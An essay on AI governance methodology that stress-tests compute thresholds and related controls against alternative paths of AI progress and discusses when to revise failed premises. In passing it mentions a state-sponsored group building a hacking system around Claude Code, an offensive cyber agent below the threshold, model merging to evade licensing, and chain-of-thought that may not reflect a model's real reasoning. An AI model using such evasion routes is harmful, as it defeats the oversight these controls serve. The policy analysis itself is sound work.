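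Developers can also spend inference compute during training. They run their best model for a long time on each problem, check the results, and train a new model on the good ones. If developers do this once, they get more high-quality data and can resume scaling up pretraining, which changes little for governance. If they do it repeatedly, progress could become much faster.

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, worked this way. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose. The better network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Even without search, the final network played about as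 well as a human professional.

Go is easier to learn from than most uses of language because every game has a clear winner. Ord says it is not at all clear that the method would work for language models, since the gains might level off after a few rounds. If the method did work, the gains could stay hidden inside a company, so he favours making companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

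### How Ord's conclusion changed

Ord's original essay appeared in February 2025, and GovAI published a revised version that October. In February, he wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. In October, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on them. He also changed the start of a heading from "Breaking the strategy" to "Complicate the strategy", and wrote that the value of securing weights falls only "somewhat".

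Ord also changed some of the argument in the October version. He says that thresholds need not be abandoned, because models trained with large amounts of compute also benefit from more inference. He notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account. He qualifies the claim about theft, since someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks may now find more models good enough. He dropped his February objection that a threshold including inference would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself.

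Both versions of Ord's paper include the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27. If a threshold has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones by itself, this example is enough to show that it fails. A threshold that only decides which models to examine first would still be useful, though it would miss some models. A paper that cites Ord for the view that thresholds are obsolete should say that it is citing the February version.

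### Abilities that arrive after training

Inference is one of several ways to get better results from a model without improving the model itself. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains. Some come from tools and software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Such systems take skill to build but cost far less than pretraining, and once the method for building one is known, it can spread freely.

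Other gains come from assets the developer never had, such as classified data or a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

Another possible development is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. The weights of today's language models are largely fixed after training, partly because a model that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. If developers solve this problem, a model could lose its safety training by accident, or a malicious user could teach it something dangerous.

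All of this makes it harder to predict from pre-release tests what a model will later be able to do. *The Inference Gap* describes an "evaluation staleness gap", in which testers use a fixed inference budget but customers later run the model with a larger one. According to the paper's poster, smaller models that reason for longer can outperform models 14 times their size running at standard settings. The paper also describes a "reasoning opacity gap", because some developers hide the chain of thought from auditors, and a visible chain of thought doesn't always reflect what caused the answer.

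These gaps get worse when a model works as an agent, since one task can call the model hundreds of times. The poster gives the example of a cybersecurity agent whose base model falls below the compute threshold and scores as safe on its own. With web access and the ability to run code, the agent can list a target's weak points, try attacks and look up newly published flaws.

The poster's main real-world case is less convincing. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, and R1 matched the reported performance of o1. This shows that a model below the threshold can match the leading models of its time, but not that inference was the reason, because o1 also reasoned at length and OpenAI never published its training compute. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

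Goemans and colleagues give a clearer example. A Qwen3 model with only four billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers applied a new inference-scaling method.

Critics can reply that the base model still limits what a system can do, and many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but argue that more people can cause harm as widely available models improve, even if the best results still need the best model. Which point matters more depends on the harm. An attack that needs a fixed level of skill becomes available to more people every year, while an attack on well-defended systems may always need a frontier model.

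Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, whose models are the main target of rules on model developers. They don't propose replacing those rules, but they want some duties to fall on companies that build on the models. Readers should consider the authors' employer when judging that recommendation.

### Four measures under five alternatives

The example below uses four measures loosely based on the senators' framework:

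- Compute threshold: a developer needs a licence for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and for no other model.
- Securing weights: the developer protects the weights so that outsiders cannot get the model's abilities by theft.
- Reporting by compute providers: companies that rent out computing power report large customers, so that the government knows who is training frontier models.
- Testing before release: the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, and the licence relies on the results.

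The alternatives also need to be stated precisely. In one, pretraining compute stays level while users use 100 times more inference compute on hard tasks. In another, developers have models reason at length to produce training data, and the finished model no longer needs the extra inference. In a third, continual learning changes the model's weights during use. In a fourth, the weights stay fixed and gains come from tools and software that outsiders build around them. In a fifth, developers train models across dozens of small data centres and lose little efficiency.

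| Alternative | Compute threshold | Securing weights | Reporting by compute providers | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inference at deployment | Failing: models below the line can match models above it | Weakened: attackers can get more from models they don't need to steal | Weakened: more companies can supply the compute | Weakened: a larger inference budget brings out abilities the tests missed |
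| Inference used in training | Holding, if the total includes compute for producing training data | Holding: the weights contain the gains | Weakened: producing training data can look like ordinary use | Weakened: a company may use the model internally long before release |
| Continual learning | Weakened: the model keeps changing after the count | Weakened: every copy that has learned something needs protection | Weakened: providers see the original run but not the later learning | Failing: the model in use is no longer the model that passed |
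| Tools and software around the model | Weakened: the count leaves out the tools | Holding: the best tools still need a strong model | Weakened: building tools takes little compute | Weakened: testers cannot anticipate every tool |
| Training over many sites | Holding: the total is the same, though harder for outsiders to check | Weakened: there are more sites to guard | Failing: each provider sees only a small customer | Holding: testers examine the finished model wherever its training took place |

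Some of these marks have better support than others. Work by Ord and by Goemans and colleagues supports most of the marks for deployment inference and for tools, and all the testing marks except the one for many sites. The failing mark for provider reports is based on *Beyond Training*, which describes training methods that need so little communication between sites that each site's activity looks like ordinary computing. The other marks for continual learning, and the marks for securing weights in rows other than deployment and tools, are inferences from how the measures work.

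No alternative directly makes more than one of the four measures fail, but using them all together gives less protection than this suggests because they depend on each other. If only models above the threshold need a licence, a dangerous model below it also escapes the tests and any security duties that come with the licence. A team should therefore check how each measure marked as failing affects the rest of the proposal. Here, the easiest improvement may be to require testing for some models that don't need a licence.

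The alternatives can also happen together. Agents already combine more inference with more tools, and a measure that each alone weakens might fail under both. Testing all ten pairs of the five alternatives would add 40 marks to the table, so it is more practical to test only the pairs that developers already use. *The Futures Toolkit* also suggests checking which combinations of outcomes could plausibly occur together and discarding the rest.

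### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter. Even *Beyond Training*, which criticizes current rules, calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen".

The reply works much better for harmless models that the threshold catches than for dangerous models that it misses. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, of which five are dangerous. The threshold picks out 30 models, including four of the dangerous ones. Later tests can clear the other 26, so including them wastes only some time and money. The fifth dangerous model goes undetected because it falls below the threshold and nobody tests it.

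More inference at deployment mainly increases the number of dangerous models below the threshold. A threshold used as a filter would still miss these models, so it needs to cover more of them. Ord suggests keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. He warns that this would be more complicated and would make the boundary less clear.

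The alternative is to classify models by what they can do when testers give them a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU could do this under its existing law, but California would have to change SB 53. Since testers can't run these tests until the model exists, the best arrangement is probably a compute threshold for early notice and a capability test for models that the threshold misses.

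### Repairs and their own premises

*The Inference Gap* proposes repairs that don't depend on a research breakthrough. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The paper suggests adding these duties to the EU's code of practice. The duties work when a provider runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose a larger budget, so a declared limit has little effect on those models.

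Goemans and colleagues also propose that testers estimate what an attacker with a certain budget could get from a model in a certain time, since testers can't find the most that a model could ever do. Developers would then watch public benchmarks and code-sharing sites for new techniques and retest their models when one appeared. Another option is to put duties on the company instead of the model, so that the duties apply whatever method the company uses. This suits large developers but does little about open-weight models with thousands of users, and according to the paper it could turn into box-ticking.

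Each repair brings premises of its own, which belong in the register:

| Problem | Possible repair | What the repair assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fails with more inference at deployment | Add a lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length | Users cannot make good use of more than about 720 times the normal inference compute |
| Testing fails with continual learning | Repeat the tests at fixed intervals and after large changes | The developer can inspect every copy that learns |
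| Provider reports fail with many sites | Lower the reporting size and have one body combine the reports | That body can tell which small customers belong to the same project |
| Testing is weakened by new tools | Retest when a tool sharply raises public benchmark scores | The public learns of the tool before an attacker uses it |

*Beyond Training* gives some idea of which repairs are practical. It examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use, and finds that major providers already have commercial technology that supports 15 of them. For instance, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request, so a regulator could ask for records of reasoning budgets without waiting for new technology.

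That figure of 15 measures whether a product exists, not whether it would stop a determined opponent. The same study rates 13 of the 20 methods adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs models on its own hardware. These ratings are mostly one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five.

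The study also specifies when a regulator can safely move a control from training to inference. Nine of the methods, such as identifying customers, give similar coverage at either stage as long as developers can't easily swap training compute for inference compute. If they can, a regulator who watches only one stage will miss whatever moves to the other. Controls based on the chips themselves, such as tracking their location, then become more important because both stages need chips.

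Rules based on inference compute would also go out of date. *Beyond Training* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and predicts that efficiency gains will erode inference limits in the same way. A reporting rule for large inference jobs would therefore need its own review date.

### Assuming the worst from the start

A team can avoid filling in a table by designing for difficult conditions from the beginning. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, took this approach when they studied how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

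- Developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort. Verification would require special hardware in the data centres and a shared facility for running confidential tests, which both sides had checked. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify.

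This method is attractive because a scheme built for hard conditions should also work in easier ones. A team that assumed many small training sites would not have written a provider-reporting rule that depends on large customers. But the scheme may cost more than turns out to be necessary, because inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Planning for the worst case helps less when there is more than one. Using inference compute for training puts more of a model's ability into its weights, which makes theft more serious. Using it at deployment means a thief gains less from the weights, but it makes weaker models more dangerous. A team that prepared only for theft would be unprepared for the danger from weaker models.

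A design based on pessimistic assumptions can still include an optimistic one. Harack and colleagues base their verification scheme on the expectation that specialised chips will remain central to AI however its paradigms evolve. *Beyond Training* describes the compression of capable models onto consumer hardware as a trend already under way. A team copying the Oxford approach should also assume that a dangerous model could run on an ordinary computer, and check which parts of the scheme would still work.

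### Comparing models of the same risk

The marks in a stress table are judgements, so two careful people may mark the same provision differently. Jackson and colleagues suggest handling such uncertainty in risk modelling by building several models with different assumptions. Similar answers should increase confidence, while differences show which assumptions matter most.

Models can be useful even when their estimates differ. Two models might give very different figures for the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks and still rank the same three defences in the same order. A governance team could ask whether a lower compute threshold beats regular retesting under every alternative way AI could develop. If it does, the team can choose it without deciding which alternative is likely.

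The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues say that setting a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough to set priorities.

Weather forecasters combine their models into an average, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They can do this because they have a long record of forecasts and outcomes. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so any weights would rest mostly on opinion. Comparing the models side by side is more honest than publishing a single average, which would look more precise than the evidence allows.

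### Inviting outsiders to attack the proposal

Outsiders can find problems that the authors would never have put in the table. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a policy sprint where participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, with licences that depend largely on training compute. One participant tested the plan against China's political system.

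Most of the weaknesses this participant found were institutional. The plan relies on national regulators that are sufficiently independent of politicians, which is unrealistic in a one-party state. It also needs local officials to enforce rules against companies that bring their regions growth and prestige. The participant suggested aiming for competence and outside verification instead, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside national bodies.

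The exercise also produced a technical scenario missing from the table above. A laboratory trains several models separately, each below the compute threshold, and merges them into a much more capable system. Each training run complies with the rule, so the laboratory passes a basic audit. The obvious fix is to count every component's compute towards the merged system, which requires the regulator to know where the components came from.

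A red team usually shows that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. One participant supported points about institutions with examples from Chinese regulation, such as local governments under-reporting air pollution, but had no comparable case of a laboratory merging models to avoid a licence. A team that receives this kind of criticism should add the scenario to its stress test and ask a technical adviser how well model merging works.

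### How stress tests fail

An easy mistake is to test a proposal only against alternatives that are already popular. All five in the table above have been discussed in published work, so they are a poor test of whether a proposal would survive a development nobody expected. Jackson and colleagues note that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of risk scenarios is complete, and that an incomplete set may underestimate the total risk. A table with few failing marks is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is safe. If every alternative comes from the same few papers, the team should ask an outsider to suggest another.

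Gains from secret assets would be a good addition because fewer people discuss them. If a government combines a licensed model with classified data on pathogens, the developer's tests before release could miss the resulting danger. Provider reports and the compute threshold would not reveal it either. To address this, the proposal would have to involve the government that holds the data, which none of the four measures does.

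Teams can also go wrong by giving every alternative equal weight. Suppose a holding mark scores 1, a weakened mark 0.5 and a failing mark 0. The table below compares equal weights with illustrative weights of 40% for deployment inference, 25% for tools, 20% for inference in training, 10% for continual learning and 5% for many sites.

| Measure | Score with equal weights | Score with unequal weights |
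|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Compute threshold | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Testing before release | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Reporting by compute providers | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The compute threshold falls from second place to last because it fails under the alternative with the most weight. The weights show how much attention each alternative deserves, and they are not probabilities because several alternatives can happen at once. The team should give a reason and a date for each weight, and shouldn't dismiss a failure that could cause a catastrophe just because the proposal scores well on average.

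DPMC warns of confirmation bias when people apply policies to scenarios. Authors who assess their own work tend to find reasons why a provision would still hold. A warning sign is a column of "holds" marks with vague explanations, such as "regulators would adapt". The team can ask someone who didn't write the provision to make the strongest case that it fails under each alternative.

The opposite danger is to repair a proposal until it requires nothing. "Developers shall manage the risks of their systems appropriately, whatever methods they use" would hold under every alternative in the table, but it would also let a developer carry on as before. After each round of repairs, the team should name one thing the provision would require a developer to do differently and describe what a violation would look like. If nobody can do either, the earlier version was better, even if it failed under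 one of the alternatives.

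## Deciding that a premise has failed and revising the proposal

When a signpost appears, the register's owner knows that something has changed, but not whether the premise has failed. A developer might release a smaller model because making models bigger has stopped improving them, or because it is short of chips. The owner has to work out which explanation fits and then how much of the proposal to change.

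### The cost of each mistake

The owner can keep a premise that has failed. The United States did this with its export controls on computers, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep other countries from designing missiles and nuclear weapons with them. It defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. By the late 1990s, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006. For nearly seven years, American companies bore the costs of a rule that did little to improve security.

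The owner can also discard a premise that still holds. The proposal then loses a working control that may be impossible to restore. If a government relaxes its limits on chip exports because chips no longer seem to matter, it can't recall the chips already exported if it changes its mind. The author also loses credibility, and officials may ignore the next warning.

Reacting faster reduces one mistake and increases the other, so no policy of "always update" or "wait for proof" avoids both.

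### The pretraining wall

In early 2025, many people thought that pretraining had stopped yielding improvements. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI, in force or in draft, relied on the premise that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. He thought this premise might soon fail.

Caputo's evidence was mostly indirect. Journalists had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Some leading researchers blamed a shortage of training data, and the best models were all performing at around the level of GPT-4. Caputo also cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models used around 15 trillion.

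The data figures suggest a more distant limit than the press reports do. If developers enlarge their models in proportion to the data, compute grows with the square of the data, so 20 times more text allows 400 times more compute. Compute growing fivefold a year would reach that limit in about 3.7 years, in late 2028. Caputo accepted that the estimate put the limit a few generations away, but he gave weight to the reports that companies were already in trouble.

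He expected that if the wall was real, large companies would need fewer chips, which would let many more developers catch up. Export controls on chips might then become useless. He acknowledged that others disagreed, that a breakthrough could revive pretraining, and that the change might be "a brief interlude before some form of scaling returns".

For a while, events seemed to support him. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many users in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) then concluded that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The estimates in Epoch AI's database, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, are too rough to show which model used more.

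But Epoch AI explained this without assuming that scaling had hit a wall. The new reasoning methods let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, with $2 million spent on post-training in both cases, $20 million of pretraining under the new methods could match $200 million under the old ones. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it improved a smaller one.

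Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a 10^27 FLOP run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. It calls the slowdown "a pause, not a halt".

The slowdown itself seems to have been real. 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on leaks, reports SemiAnalysis's view that OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 still rested on base models from the GPT-4o era. SemiAnalysis also believed OpenAI had since overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model. OpenAI has not confirmed that history, but its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

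Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the company's internal measurements of pretraining progress. The measurements use log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. Lower scores are better.

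According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8, and the decline accelerated steeply in 2026. A score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.91). OpenAI says a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

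Much less is public about compute. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is an average since 2020, so it can't show whether growth slowed in 2025 or 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold yearly growth from there would give a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and no developer has disclosed a run that large. Raschka says he would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the axis. Without that version of the chart, outsiders can tell that OpenAI's pretraining improved but not how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

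### Stalled, or no longer the only route

Much of the confusion in 2025 came from treating several claims as one:

| Claim | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 | Consequence for a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has stalled | Press reports, GPT-4.5 | False at OpenAI | Would have been a reason to replace the threshold |
| Pretraining is no longer the only route to capability | o1, GPT-5 | True since September 2024 | Add a test for models below the threshold |
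| Better pretraining needs more compute | Scaling laws | Weakening | Review the number and the stand-in |

The middle claim is enough to justify most of what Caputo recommended, including more transparency and regulators with more technical skill, so those recommendations still hold after the return of pretraining. His warning about export controls depended much more on the wall being real and on chips becoming plentiful as demand fell. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has instead grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

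The bottom row shows why the return of pretraining doesn't make the threshold reliable again. Magic, a small American developer, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, and the resulting model predicted text better than every open base model the company tested. That run used around 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Predicting text well doesn't show what a model could do after post-training, but a register owner should treat these results as a warning about any premise that links capability to a fixed amount of compute.

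Another false alarm could come soon if training runs stop getting longer around 2027 and compute growth slows. That slowdown would be evidence about schedules and chip supplies, not about whether larger runs still produce better models.

### A rule for deciding

Before acting, the owner needs to know how many independent signals there are, how much the premise matters to the proposal, and how much harm waiting would cause.

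Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a premise has failed, and that each new signal is three times as likely if it has failed as if it hasn't. The starting odds are 1 to 4. One signal raises them to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three independent signals raise them to 27 to 4, or 87%. But if three newspaper articles all depend on the same few disappointed employees, they count as roughly one signal, and the probability rises only to about 43%.

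A useful signal must also be more likely under one explanation than under another. GPT-5's modest size was about as likely if chips were scarce as if scaling had stopped improving models, so it should have changed the estimate very little. A large training run that used plenty of new data and still failed to reduce the model's prediction error would have been much stronger evidence.

The owner can then compare the two mistakes. Let D be the cost of acting if the premise still holds, and K the cost of waiting if it has failed. K is the harm each month multiplied by the number of months until better evidence is likely. If p is the probability that the premise has failed, the owner should act when:

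p > D / (D + K)

Suppose an owner in early 2025 gave the wall a 43% chance. Adding a capability test to the senators' framework would have done fairly little harm if the wall turned out to be false, so D might be 1 and K might be 4. The owner should act above 20%, so they should add the test. Relaxing chip controls would have been hard to reverse, so D might be 4 and K only 1. That change needs more than 80%, so the owner should leave the controls alone.

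The numbers are judgements, and people can choose them to get the answer they want, so it helps to write down D and K before the signal arrives. A team can also fool itself by redefining the signpost, for instance by deciding that a model which passed the agreed biology test "doesn't really count". If the register's history shows that someone changed a signpost in the week the event occurred, somebody outside the team should review the decision.

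If the premise isn't load-bearing, K is close to zero. The owner can record the failure and leave the proposal as it is.

### Repairs from cheapest to most expensive

Changing a number is usually the easiest revision. The Clinton administration raised its supercomputer limit from 195 million operations a second to 1,500 million in 1994, and after five more increases it reached 85,000 million in 2000. This works while the measure still tracks the danger. No limit would have worked once buyers could build clusters from computers that each fell below it.

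The next option is to change the stand-in. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains drive so much of the progress. If Magic's model predicts text as well as one trained with 50 times more compute, a perplexity threshold would treat the two alike, unlike a compute threshold.

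Perplexity has problems of its own as a legal measure. A score depends on the text used for the test, so regulators would need a secret test set that developers couldn't train on. They would also have to correct for the different ways models split text into tokens. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the score, so the measure would miss gains from inference as well as from tools. A developer can calculate planned compute before training starts, but can only forecast perplexity.

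Adding a second test takes more work to run, but it leaves the existing protection in place. Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a second threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Caputo suggests also counting the compute used to run a model, with cloud providers reporting unusually large jobs. He warns that this is more intrusive, since providers would have to learn what their customers were doing.

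Changing what the proposal regulates takes more work. If specialised data turned out to be essential for dangerous biological models, for example, a government could control access to the data instead of the model. Caputo thinks this might work in narrow fields, but he doubts that data will be the main constraint on AI because developers can generate so much of it. Such a change usually requires new definitions, a new regulator or both, so the team should extract the proposal's premises again.

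A researcher should withdraw a proposal only as a last resort, when its purpose has disappeared or when every repair would take more work than starting again. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, but defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and pass a replacement with a narrower definition.

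The decision rule requires less certainty for minor, reversible repairs than for major ones. A team that is 40% sure a premise has failed can lower a reporting threshold now and wait to decide whether to withdraw the proposal.

### How many models a threshold will catch

To choose a new number, a team needs to know how many models it would cover. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI compute, estimated the share that goes into training, and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. The table gives their median for the cumulative number of models, with the 90% interval in brackets:

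| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast was on track in mid-2025, when Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and the median path was at about 34, though Epoch couldn't rule out another 22. That count is too old to settle the 2026 forecast. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed at or below 10^26 FLOP, which hints that the count above that line may be running below the forecast.

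Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The two forecasts share a database, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Kumar and Manning also checked their model against the counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90% intervals, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023.

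Neither forecast gives the number of models a law would cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, but a regulator might count them as two. European law would not cover models sold only in China, but it might cover a company that substantially modifies someone else's model.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. For a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number. It could also set the threshold once every three months, so that developers would know it in advance.

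Such a rule is suitable only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier. Kumar and Manning point out that danger may depend instead on the absolute amount of compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 would probably be just above it. If a rival then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would not be covered, although it would be no safer than before.

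The threshold also depends on the size of the largest training run, which developers keep secret. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and an undisclosed larger run would put the threshold in the wrong place. A reasonable compromise is a moving threshold for the most demanding duties, such as licensing, and a fixed, lower threshold for simple ones, such as notifying the regulator.

### Drafting a rule that people can correct

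The Institute for Law and AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The rule may be overinclusive, covering things it shouldn't, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. A compute threshold tends to become both. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of harmless models exceed it, and as training methods improve, a growing number of capable models stay below it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard on a common image test fell from $1,000 to $5.

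The article first advises drafters to avoid stand-ins where a direct rule would work, such as American antitrust law's ban on contracts that restrain trade. Where a stand-in is necessary, it recommends that the drafter identify it as one, state the rule's purpose in the text, and tell courts to interpret the rule in light of that purpose. It also recommends that the law require regular reviews and let an agency change the details quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, likewise recommends pairing a compute threshold with a way to update it.

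For the senators' framework, the clause might read: "The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a proxy for the ability to give serious help to a weapon maker. The oversight body shall revise the threshold when models below it show that ability."

There is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and stating a purpose outside the rule may not keep the rule from becoming obsolete. A 1992 American law became obsolete in less than six years, even though a Senate report had explained its aim. The law required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, but its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court accepted that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" and still followed the definition.

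### Whether governments use their power to update

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. It would do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force.

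California's SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so there is no track record yet. The department can't change the 10^26 threshold itself, and the legislature may ignore its advice.

Regular reviews often turn into box-ticking, according to the Institute for Law and AI, although many experts still favour them. A researcher can make a review more useful by sending the reviewers a register of the threshold's premises with the failed ones marked.

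When the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips, most of the delay came before it announced the new rule. It had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by selling modified chips that complied. The Commerce Department banned those too in October 2023, a year after the original restriction. It waived the usual 30-day wait, and the new rule took effect in less than a week.

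### The case for leaving a rule alone

A rule can be worth keeping even when the proxy it uses is wrong in many cases. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour penalises some safe drivers and permits some dangerous driving, but people can follow it and the police can enforce it. A rule that said "drive safely" would fit the purpose better but be much harder to apply. A compute threshold has similar advantages to a speed limit.

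Changing rules frequently also causes problems. A training run can last for months, and a developer that planned one under the old rule may find halfway through that it needs a licence. Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby for a weaker rule. If regulators had dropped compute thresholds because scaling had reportedly hit a wall, they would have had to consider restoring them less than two years later.

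But stability is a poor reason to keep a rule that no longer does anything, as the supercomputer controls show. A team can get most of the benefits of stability by changing rules only on announced dates, except in emergencies, and by requiring stronger evidence to reverse a recent change than to make a new one. If a proposal has changed direction twice in a year, the team is probably reacting to news.

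### Publishing the correction

Researchers who correct a paper should tell readers which version they have, when it changed, and how the conclusions were affected. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does part of this by dating the original method, keeping a changelog, and linking to a repository with the latest version. A governance paper also needs to explain how the correction affects its recommendations, because readers who used one may not be able to work that out from a change in the evidence.

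The team can number its revisions, moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 when only the evidence changes and to 2.0 when a recommendation changes. It should keep the old version available, since other papers will have cited it, and put a notice on that version's first page. It should also write directly to any officials who used the proposal, as they are unlikely to check for updates.

For an imaginary 2025 paper that accepted the wall and recommended both a capability test and looser chip controls, the notice might read:

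> **Version 2.0, 5 December 2026.** Version 1.0 (February 2025) said that pretraining had stopped producing better models. OpenAI's figures of 22 November 2026 show that this is false for its models. We withdraw recommendation 2, to relax export controls on chips, because it depended on that claim. We keep recommendation 1, to test some models below the compute threshold, because it depends on gains from reasoning and inference. We have not found public figures on how much compute OpenAI's recent pretraining runs used.

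Teams tend to soften such notices with phrases like "Updated to reflect recent developments", which hide the error from anyone who relied on it. A subtler mistake is to replace the evidence for a failed premise but leave every recommendation unchanged. Keeping a recommendation is sometimes right, as with the capability test above, but the team should then name in the notice the premise that now supports it. If the team can't, it should withdraw the recommendation too.
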